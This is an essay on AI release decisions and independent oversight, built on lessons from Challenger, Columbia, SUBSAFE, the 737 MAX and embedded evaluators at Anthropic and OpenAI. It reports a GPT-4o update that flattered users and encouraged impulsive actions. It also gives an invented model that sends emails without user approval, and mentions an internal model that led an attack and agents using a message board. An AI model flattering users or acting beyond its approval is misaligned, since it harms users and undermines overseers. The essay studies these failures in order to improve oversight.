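People who speak up may still be overruled. In June 2006 NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, both declined to endorse the launch of STS-121 because foam might break off the fuel tank. Spaceflight Now reported that it would be the first Shuttle flight with a system formally classed as an "unacceptable risk". NASA's head, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*, both dissenters accepted his decision because the crew could take refuge on the space station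 and wait for a rescue flight. The flight succeeded. Senior people took this risk deliberately and openly, which is much better than silence, but the launch went ahead despite the same kind of review that stopped STS-119 in February 2009.

### A procedure for the meeting

The following steps would have changed the Challenger call and would have spared the STS-119 reviewers part of their 14-hour day:

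1. At least two working days before the meeting, the release team sends everyone each requirement in its original words, the result, and what the test could not show. A missing result counts as a requirement the model has not met.
2. If an important result arrives late or turns out to be wrong, the chair postpones the decision.
3. The people who ran the tests present them, and the person who will decide is in the room.
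4. Each group writes down "release", "do not release" or "release with conditions" before any senior manager gives an opinion. The chair reads the answers aloud.
5. Anyone who objects names the requirement or the missing evidence and, if possible, a result that would settle the matter. They do not have to show that harm will occur.
6. The release team answers each objection in writing before the release. The objection and the answer go to managers at least two levels above the original decision, and the objector can appeal.
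7. The chair records a release with every requirement met, a delay, or a release under an exception.

The fourth step is there because Lund testified that Hardy's reaction made him wonder what he had missed. A written answer is harder to abandon without giving a reason. It also replaces the general question of whether anyone disagreed, which Reinartz asked at the end of the Challenger call and nobody answered.

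The fifth step puts the burden of proof on the release team, which has to show that the model meets limits the developer wrote beforehand. The team should not have to prove that the model is harmless, which is as impossible as the proof asked of Boisjoly. An objector can still ask for something beyond those limits, and the decision-maker may agree, but should record the request as a proposed change to the baseline.

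The sixth step comes mostly from *NPR 7120.5*, NASA's rules for managing space flight projects. A team member may agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or file a formal dissent. If there is time, the two sides write a joint account of the agreed facts, their positions and their recommendations. The dissenter receives management's decision in writing and can appeal as far as the head of NASA. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) reserves formal dissent for disagreements important enough to need a decision from higher management, which keeps minor complaints from stopping work.

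Requiring an answer matters because a channel for objections may achieve little. POGO's *Stifling Dissent*, a watchdog group's study of US government agencies, found few public cases in which such channels led to change. Some channels only make sure leaders hear about a disagreement. Others, mostly in technical agencies, investigate it and reach a conclusion. A release meeting needs the second kind, because a leader who has only heard an objection can approve the release without dealing with it.

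NASA's rules also normally leave the decision to grant an exception to the organization that set the requirement. The request must include a rationale, a risk evaluation and supporting material. Under the same rule, an AI company's safety team would decide whether a model could be released without meeting a limit the team had set, and the product team could only request an exception. The rule will accomplish little if the safety team reports to the head of product, so some developers may need an outside body that can refuse exceptions.

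### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a written standard, experienced testers and a warning when it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

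OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change rewarded the model for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users tend to like agreement. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the measurements over these impressions and finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it knew something was wrong and changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

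Some testers were worried about tone and style, but none had explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had disliked earlier updates that turned out well, so it is hard to know how much weight their impressions deserved. But the company's Model Spec, its published description of how models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. Under the first step of the procedure above, the missing test would have counted as an unmet requirement, and someone would have had to measure sycophancy before the release without the testers having to prove anything.

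The favourable trial was weak evidence on this point because it measured whether users liked the model. Users would probably like a sycophantic model too, so the result could not distinguish a better model from a more flattering one.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to expert testers and sometimes offer volunteers an early trial. It also promised to explain the known limitations of even small updates. Its most important promise was to treat problems in areas such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when other measurements looked good.

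OpenAI appears to have kept its promise about testing. Its GPT-5 system card, published that August, reported a sycophancy score (lower is better) of 0.052 for the main model and 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early measurements of real conversations, sycophancy was less common with GPT-5 than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying users.

This does not show whether OpenAI would block a launch because its testers were uneasy. The best evidence would be a model that scored well but that OpenAI held back on its testers' advice. The GPT-5 card doesn't describe such a case. OpenAI could make the promise easier to check by publishing, for each release, how many testers objected and how it responded.

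### What checklists and premortems can do

A developer could adopt every step above and still approve every model. Barkett and colleagues warn that organizations can complete all their safety processes and still fail, because drift happens within those processes. The best data on this problem come from surgery.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) studied eight hospitals in eight countries. Surgical teams began using a 19-item checklist that made them pause to confirm, for example, the patient's identity and the site of the operation. The death rate fell from 1.5 percent among 3,733 patients before the change to 0.8 percent among 3,955 patients after it, and the rate of major complications fell from 11 to 7 percent.

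*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 215,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but neither change was statistically significant. The data were compatible with anything from a 20 percent fall in the odds of death to a 3 percent rise. That range includes a modest benefit but not the halving of deaths found in the first study.

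The way the eight hospitals introduced the checklist probably mattered. Local teams trained staff, and researchers recorded what happened in the operating room. The share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 56 to 83 percent. In Ontario, the government required hospitals to report their checklist use publicly, and they reported using it in nearly every operation. Neither study had a control group, so other improvements could explain part of the gain in the eight hospitals, which also had more deaths and complications to prevent.

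Reports that a checklist was completed can be badly wrong. For *Implementing a surgical checklist* (2012), Levy, Senter and colleagues watched 142 operations on children at a hospital whose records showed full compliance with the part of the checklist done before the first cut. No team completed every item, and teams completed about four of the 13 on average.

A release checklist can fail in the same way. People can tick an item such as "The committee has considered all objections" in a second without doing anything else, whereas "Attach each group's written answer" at least requires them to produce the answers. A developer should also record how often its meetings delay a release, restrict it or order another test. If 30 meetings in a row change nothing, the models may have been excellent, or the committee may approve whatever it sees. The developer could find out which by running a practice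 meeting with a serious fault planted in the evidence.

Barkett and colleagues also recommend premortems, in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the method in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). He wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. The 1989 experiment he cited, by Deborah Mitchell and colleagues, examined the explanations people gave for events but did not test whether they could predict real failures.

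Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the method more directly in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*. They had 178 participants assess a university's plan for handling a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered people's confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons or simply criticizing it did. Lower confidence helps only if people were overconfident, and the study did not measure whether they went on to make better decisions.

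A premortem takes so little time that it is worth trying anyway. Before the meeting, each participant could spend ten minutes imagining that the company had to withdraw the model a month after release, and writing down why. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, so one of them might well have written it down. The release team should then match each plausible failure to a test that would reveal it, so that the premortem doesn't become a formality.

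### A worked exception record

In this invented case, a developer wants to release a model that handles email and writes software. The model meets every requirement except one, because it sometimes sends an email without asking the user. It also finds security flaws in customers' software that the current model misses. Retraining it would take about eight weeks.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Original requirement | "The model never sends a message without the user's approval." Limit: no failures in 3,000 email tasks |
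| Result | 6 failures in 3,000 |
| Reason for the request | Retraining would delay better security checks by about eight weeks |
| Evidence that release is safe | A separate program holds every email until the user approves it. It stopped all 6, and then all of another 1,000 deliberate attempts |
| Objection 1, security engineer | The program doesn't cover email sent through a web browser. **Answer:** correct; the release will block webmail sites |
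| Objection 2, tester | Users will approve emails without reading them. **Answer:** not resolved; staff will study this in a volunteer trial and report by day 30 |
| Approved by | Head of the safety team that owns the requirement |
| Limits | Up to 100,000 email tasks a week; no new tools |
| Expires | After 60 days, or when the developer proposes the next model, whichever comes first |
| Ends early if | Any unapproved email gets out by any route, or the model makes more than 15 attempts in a new sample of 3,000 tasks |
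| When it ends | Engineers turn off email for this model the same day. It stays off until a model passes the original test |

The extra 1,000 attempts are essential because, by the formula used earlier for safe flights, a program that stopped six emails out of six could still miss up to 39 percent of them. A clean result in 1,000 attempts lowers that limit to 0.3 percent. At 100,000 tasks a week, the model would try to send about 200 unapproved emails, and the program would probably let through fewer than one.

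That estimate assumes the model behaves with customers as it did in the tests and doesn't find another way to send email. The security engineer had already found another way, so the exception ends if an email gets out by any route. The threshold of 15 attempts allows for chance variation. If the true rate is still 6 in 3,000, only about one new sample in 2,000 would contain more than 15 attempts.

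The committee has to meet to restore email, but not to end the exception. If it had to meet to turn email off, those who wanted to keep the feature could ask for proof of harm, which would shift the burden of proof back to the people urging caution. The exception also expires after 60 days without a meeting, and the committee then needs new evidence to restore email, such as a retrained model that passes.

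This kind of exception works only if the developer can withdraw the model or switch off part of it. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in about a day because it ran the model on its own computers. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, so an expiry date would have no effect. The record above would also be unsuitable for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because the condition that ended the exception could be a catastrophe.

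### The cost of delaying harmless releases

A strict procedure will delay some models that would have done no harm. Suppose a two-week delay costs the developer and its customers $10 million, releasing a model with a serious fault would cause $500 million of harm, and two more weeks of testing would find the fault four times out of five. When the fault exists, the delay prevents an average of $400 million in harm, so it is worth the cost if the chance of a fault is above 10/400, or 2.5 percent. At exactly 2.5 percent, 39 out of 40 delays would hold back a model without the fault. A manager looking back at those 39 might conclude that the rule was far too strict, although it was breaking even.

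The calculation can also support release. If the chance of a fault were 0.5 percent, the same delay would cost five times what it saved. Needless delays also do harm because people stop taking objections seriously when nearly all of them turn out to be unfounded. The developer will usually know the cost of a delay better than the chance of a fault. It also bears much of the cost of a delay, while much of the harm from a fault would fall on other people, so its own estimate is likely to be biased toward release.

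If the current model has a dangerous fault that the new one fixes, waiting prolongs the danger. OpenAI was right not to spend two weeks reviewing its decision to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o. A return to a version with a better record, or a change that only adds restrictions, should have a faster approval process than a release that gives a model new abilities.

The developer can make caution less disruptive by delaying only the disputed part of a release. If the safety team had refused the exception for the email model, customers could still have used its security checks immediately, with email turned off during the eight weeks of retraining.

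## Giving people outside the release team the power to stop

A safety team that can refuse an exception on paper may be unable to do so in practice. The product team might control its budget, decide which test results it sees, or get a senior manager to overrule it the same afternoon. An independent authority is a person or body that can stop a release and does not depend on the release team for funding, information or promotion. Five questions help to judge how close a body comes to that:

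1. Funding: could the people under review cut the reviewers' budget or pay?
2. Access: can reviewers get information without the consent of the people under review?
3. Own tests: can they run a test that the release team would rather not see?
4. Power to stop: does work halt when they say no, and who can overrule them?
5. Publication: can they tell the public what they found?

### NASA's safety offices between Challenger and Columbia

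After Challenger, the Presidential Commission recommended a NASA safety office with "direct authority" throughout the agency and independence from its programmes. NASA created an office in July 1986, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which investigated the loss of a second Shuttle, found that the head of the office never received that authority. Safety staff around the agency still depended on other programmes and centres for money.

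Several reviewers questioned the independence of NASA's safety organization before the agency lost the Shuttle Columbia in 2003. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audited US government agencies, found that safety offices at NASA's centres got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to oversee. NASA did not centralize the funding. In 1999 a team that NASA had appointed after several close calls warned that the Shuttle programme was using past success to justify greater risk, and that its safety organization was not independent enough. In 2002 a task force supported by RAND proposed that an independent safety body hold one of "three keys" to every launch, with NASA and its main contractor holding the others.

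The Shuttle programme's budget lost 40 percent of its purchasing power in a decade. A 1996 contract moved much of the safety work to a private company and removed tens of thousands of government inspections. NASA's outside advisory panel reviewed the contract that November and concluded that it had not created unacceptable risks. The panel's formal independence did not guarantee that it would give a warning.

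The design requirements for the Shuttle's external fuel tank did not allow it to shed debris that could damage the orbiter, but its insulating foam came off on most flights. Technicians repaired the orbiter's heat tiles after each landing, and managers came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, a large piece of foam broke away during STS-112 and dented a booster. Managers did not classify this as an anomaly. They asked engineers to find the cause by December, then moved the deadline to 6 February 2003. The chart for the next flight described the tank as "safe to fly with no new concerns".

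Two Shuttles launched before the new deadline, and the second was Columbia. A piece of foam from the same part of the tank hit its left wing on 16 January. Engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. As at Thiokol, engineers had to show there was a danger before anyone would collect the evidence. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

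NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board in early briefings that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. The board found instead that safety staff had said little and that the agency had tolerated foam strikes "without sufficient engineering justification". The board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) concludes that inadequate concern over anomalies, a silent safety programme and schedule pressure had all returned. Vaughan testified to the board and then joined its staff, so its agreement with her does not independently confirm her theory. Even a well-funded safety office might have accepted the foam, since most engineers had stopped regarding it as dangerous, but the office could at least have ordered tests of what foam does to a wing. Investigators ran such a test after the accident, and the foam knocked a large hole in a wing panel.

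The board wanted a separate technical authority that would be responsible for the Shuttle's requirements, have sole power to waive them, and decide what counted as an anomaly. Headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA set up an engineering centre with its own budget for tests. Over the next few years, it gave authority over technical requirements to engineers and safety staff who did not report to programme managers.

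The first flight after Columbia, in July 2005, also shed a large piece of foam. It missed the orbiter, but NASA grounded the fleet for nearly a year. That decision is the best evidence of a change, because managers had previously taken such misses as reassurance. The head of NASA could still overrule the new authorities, as he did for STS-121, though the reviewers of STS-119 waited until they had the evidence they wanted. All 22 flights after Columbia landed safely, but that is too few to prove that the reforms worked.

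### The Navy's SUBSAFE programme

The US Navy's submarine force has a much better record. On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. Investigators thought a pipe joint had probably burst and flooded the engine room, and that the crew could not empty the ballast tanks fast enough to surface. During Thresher's last stay in the shipyard, testers had examined 145 pipe joints and found about 14 percent below standard. If that sample was typical, about 400 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 such joints were substandard when it went to sea.

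The Navy started SUBSAFE that December. It covers only the parts of a submarine that keep water out or help the crew recover from flooding, and it works in three connected ways.

Before a submarine can dive without restrictions, the Navy must certify that every covered part meets its requirements. Inspectors look for what the Navy calls "objective quality evidence", such as a measurement or test result that someone else can check, and a signature alone is not enough. If workers later open a certified joint, its certification lapses until they have documented and tested the repair.

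Auditors also check each submarine before certification, and periodically audit the shipyards and other organizations that do the work. The audit teams include specialists from other yards, who know the job but do not work for the manager under review. Headquarters must undergo audits too.

The Navy separates technical decisions from the schedule. A programme manager controls the budget and the delivery date but may choose only among options that a separate engineering authority has approved. A third office, responsible for safety and quality, checks that both have followed the rules. All of these people work for the Navy, so a body inside an organization can be independent if its staff do not answer to whoever must deliver on time.

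Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. It has since lost only USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard for reasons that remain uncertain. Scorpion did not have SUBSAFE certification because the Navy had postponed part of the work, and the Navy has never lost a certified submarine at sea.

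Only three of the 16 losses happened after the end of the Second World War, and Thresher's was the only one of those that SUBSAFE would plausibly have prevented. Of the other two, one followed a battery explosion and one a collision. One preventable loss in 18 years implies an average of 3.5 over the next 63, and the chance of none would be e^(−3.5), or about 3 percent. If the true rate had been half as high, the chance would be 17 percent. Counting all 16 losses gives a rate of one every three years and a chance of less than one in a billion, but that comparison is unfair because the 13 earlier losses included many in primitive boats.

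The record is good evidence for SUBSAFE, but weaker than it first appears, because the Navy also improved its designs, operated fewer submarines and trained its nuclear crews exceptionally strictly. The Soviet Union and Russia lost several nuclear submarines in the same period, so modern technology alone was not enough, although the two navies differed in many other ways.

SUBSAFE has had its own failures. By the mid-1980s, audits and equipment breakdowns suggested that discipline had slipped. The Navy gave the safety and quality office more independence in 1985 and began a wider review, which the Challenger disaster made more urgent. In a more troubling case, the head of metallurgy at a Tacoma foundry faked strength tests between 1985 and 2017 on at least 240 batches of submarine steel, about half of what the foundry made for the Navy. Audits missed the fraud, which came to light when a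 colleague noticed suspicious results. Even in a strict programme, reviewers who only read other people's test results can be deceived for a long time.

### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the legal power to stop the 737 MAX, but relied on Boeing for much of the information it needed to use that power. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees check designs on its behalf. By the time Boeing developed the MAX, it chose and managed these employees itself. About 1,500 people did this work, and an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw them.

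The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing originally meant it to act only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and to move the tail surface by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. It later extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. An international panel of regulators found in 2019 that separate groups had received fragments of the information about MCAS, so few people at the FAA could see what the change meant. There was structural secrecy between Boeing and the FAA as well as within each of them.

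MCAS contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. A US House committee later published the results of a 2016 Boeing survey. Among respondents who did work on the FAA's behalf, 39 percent perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

More access would not have been enough. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the fault was not fixed. The agency issued instructions to pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came less than five months after the first, and the FAA grounded the MAX only after many other countries had done so.

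In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf. In 2024 an expert panel reported that Boeing's reorganized system still left room for retaliation against these employees, for example through their pay.

The following scores are rough judgements of how each arrangement worked in practice.

| Body | Funding | Access | Own tests | Power to stop | Publication |
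|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA safety offices, 1986–2003 | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| NASA technical authorities after Columbia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly; the head of NASA can overrule | Partly |
| SUBSAFE authorities | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Boeing employees acting for the FAA | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| The FAA itself | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes, but used late | Yes |

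SUBSAFE has done well with almost no public reporting, probably because its reviewers can keep a submarine from diving. Outside evaluators of AI can rarely stop a release, although they can often publish what they find.

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The next month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's staff had begun work. Six of them have company equipment, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Employees may share information with them as they would with colleagues.

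METR's funding is fairly independent of Anthropic, but its access depends on Anthropic's permission. As in the Hugging Face investigation, METR accepts free use of models but no payment, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026).

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require redactions in categories set beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Сизов (2026) quotes these terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. They improve on the terms of METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which participating companies approved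 which non-public information could appear.

In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Without METR's access, an outside reader of Anthropic's report would have had little basis for that judgement. But the review appeared 16 weeks after the date it examined, and METR had no power to halt anything in the meantime.

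Readers also had to take much of the reasoning on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But it said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which gives other researchers more reason to want to see it. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from this assessment, so later reports will show whether limiting redactions to narrower categories makes much difference.

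### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman made a similar promise of "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organizations with more limited roles:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says it can publicly explain the limits on its work.
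- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
- Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, is to spend six weeks from early December checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire is to study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks OpenAI chose its evaluators well but has not kept Altman's promise. He compares Goodfire's role to contract work, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI does not pay Transluce, but OpenAI approves which Transluce staff take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

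Two of the restrictions are especially important. Apollo cannot publish something an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, though Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm it. If an assessor had heard in early June that an OpenAI team had found agents using a message board, the assessor would have needed either the logs or OpenAI's cooperation to report it under this rule. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, such as the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

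Assessors' conversations with employees are also limited. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion with an employee who is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce has planned a second phase for early 2027, which should show whether the relationships are deepening.

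### Who can delay, redact or veto

| Body | Funding | Access | Own tests | Power to stop a release | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No | Mostly; Anthropic can redact |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly; released models only |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | – | Partly | Yes | No | Partly; OpenAI can request redactions |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Partly | Mostly | – | Yes | – |
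| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | By agreement | Yes | No | Partly |
| European Commission | Yes | By law | By law | Only once a model is on the market | Partly |

A dash marks missing information. None of the outside evaluators can delay a release, and each company can remove at least some material from the evaluators' reports.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. When Delaware's attorney general approved OpenAI's new corporate structure in October 2025, she said the committee could require safety measures, including halting a release. Its members are part-time directors, so they depend on others to find problems. Anthropic has no exact equivalent. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has a say over certain risk reports and external reviews, but the company's managers make the ordinary release decisions.

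Government testing also leaves most decisions to the developer. The UK institute tests models by agreement with companies and could not hold back GPT-5.5 when the institute did not have time to check OpenAI's fix. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation likewise began with voluntary agreements. The European Commission has the strongest legal powers. The EU's AI Act lets it evaluate a model, demand information and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. But the Act does not require the Commission's approval before release, and withdrawal comes too late if someone has already copied the weights or used the model to do serious damage.

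At OpenAI, the assessors look for problems and the committee can act on them. Under Transluce's published terms, the committee will receive its full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes to the committee directly, but no release has to wait for Transluce's work. OpenAI could make this arrangement much more useful by committing not to release a new flagship model until the committee has received the assessors' latest findings and answered any serious objection in writing.

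### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Outside reviewers rely on employees who are willing to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

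The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both sides could be partly right. An employee can have a good reason to talk to an evaluator and still share something the rules forbid. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without seeing the policy, the messages and how OpenAI treated similar breaches that had nothing to do with safety. Whoever is right, many employees will avoid the evaluators altogether if they do not know which conversations could get them fired.

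The approved lists that OpenAI introduced five weeks later make some boundaries clearer but also narrower. California's SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with the power to investigate, but it does not mention private evaluators. A developer should therefore give staff written permission for ordinary discussions with its evaluators, and have someone outside management review any dismissal that involves contact with them.

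### Do outsiders know enough?

Critics of outside authority often argue that only the developer understands its models. The FAA's experience gives this some support, since the agency delegated work to Boeing partly because Boeing had more of the engineers. Six METR employees at Anthropic face a similar imbalance. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

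Part of the gap comes from restricting outsiders' access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that evaluators used to see mainly the final version of a model, shortly before its release. With that access, they could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Money for specialists is less of an obstacle than it was. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

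In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. That is a good reason to distrust anyone's confident certificate of safety, including the developer's. However, many useful checks don't need such a method. An outsider with access to the records can find out whether the company ran the test it promised, which runs it discarded, and whether someone changed the limit after seeing the results. The Tacoma fraud is a reason for reviewers to run a few tests themselves as well.

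Developers have a better argument for limiting access when they cite security. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Having evaluators work on the developer's equipment, as METR does at Anthropic, reduces this risk while still letting them see the evidence.

### Can embedded reviewers stay independent?

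Reviewers who spend months in a company's offices may come to see its problems as the staff do. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a 2009 review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors were often too deferential to the banks. One employee described seeing this "capture" set in within three weeks.

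Gyges argues that METR is already too close to Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks many of these ties would disqualify an accountant from auditing a company. He also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

METR's statement that Anthropic may have crossed its own threshold is some evidence against capture, though not strong evidence, because the disagreement did not stop Anthropic from releasing a model. It would be a harder test if METR thought a finished model was too dangerous after the company had announced a launch date. Developers currently choose their own evaluators, and that choice matters most in such a situation.

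It would help to rotate the embedded reviewers so that nobody stays at one company for more than, say, a year. A second organization, with no staff on site, could review a sample of the embedded team's conclusions. The developer could also agree to a fixed term and to publishing its reasons if it ended the arrangement early, which would make it harder to replace a critical reviewer with a friendly one. But each new reviewer would need time to learn how the company works, and AI safety researchers will still share a small social world however often they rotate.

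### Where the pressure goes after a veto

Even an independent veto would not remove production pressure. Managers who cannot overrule a reviewer may try to influence what the reviewer sees, argue that a release is only "experimental", or use the model more widely inside the company while they wait. Boeing employees with delegated authority could withhold approval, but some still felt the pressure personally, as Karnofsky did under Anthropic's old promise to pause.

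This is a serious objection to giving one person broad power to decide whether a model is "safe", but it is less persuasive against a veto over specific requirements. In SUBSAFE, the engineering authority says which repairs are acceptable and the programme manager can pick the fastest of them, so the authority does not have to choose between safety and the delivery date for an entire submarine. Someone reviewing an AI model could similarly refuse a full launch but accept a release with email turned off, or one limited to 1,000 vetted users. This would give the developer a reason to look for a safer version instead of a more compliant reviewer.

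The veto should also cover important changes in internal use, where the Hugging Face attack began. Someone must be able to overrule the reviewer, or one mistaken or unreasonable person could block a useful model indefinitely. That power is probably safest with the board or one of its committees, because the executives responsible for the launch would be judging their own decision. If the board overrules the reviewer, it should publish its decision and reasons before the release, and the reviewer should be free to reply.

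## Recording and acting on near misses

A reviewer who can stop a release still needs to know of a reason to stop it. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or a remaining safeguard. It can give the reviewer that reason before an accident happens, provided people don't mistake the lack of harm for evidence of safety.

### Why near misses reassure people

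Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University asked business students, NASA staff and space-industry contractors to assess the fictional manager of an uncrewed spacecraft project. Short of time, he had skipped a peer review and had not investigated a possible design flaw. Each participant read one of three endings. In the first, the mission went smoothly. In the second, the flaw caused trouble after launch, but the spacecraft kept working because the sun happened to be in the right position. In the third, the sun was in the wrong position and the mission failed. Participants who read the second ending, a near miss, rated the manager about as highly as those who read about the smooth mission.

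*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that managers learn little from near misses because they count them as successes. In one of Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, participants operating a simulated Mars rover chose whether to drive on despite a 95 percent chance of a severe storm. Such a storm had a 40 percent chance of wrecking the wheels, so driving on carried a 38 percent risk of losing them. The researchers told half the participants that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. About three-quarters of that group drove on, compared with 13 percent of the others, according to *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, 2011).

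Both groups knew that the risk of wheel failure was 40 percent. A safe passage could reasonably have reassured people somewhat, as evidence that storms are less dangerous than the forecast implies, but the earlier luck changed how comfortable they felt with the same number. Dillon and Tinsley describe this as the difference between felt risk and calculated risk. Engineers could therefore calculate a danger correctly each time and still accept more of it. The rover was imaginary, however, so the effect may be smaller when real lives or careers are at stake.

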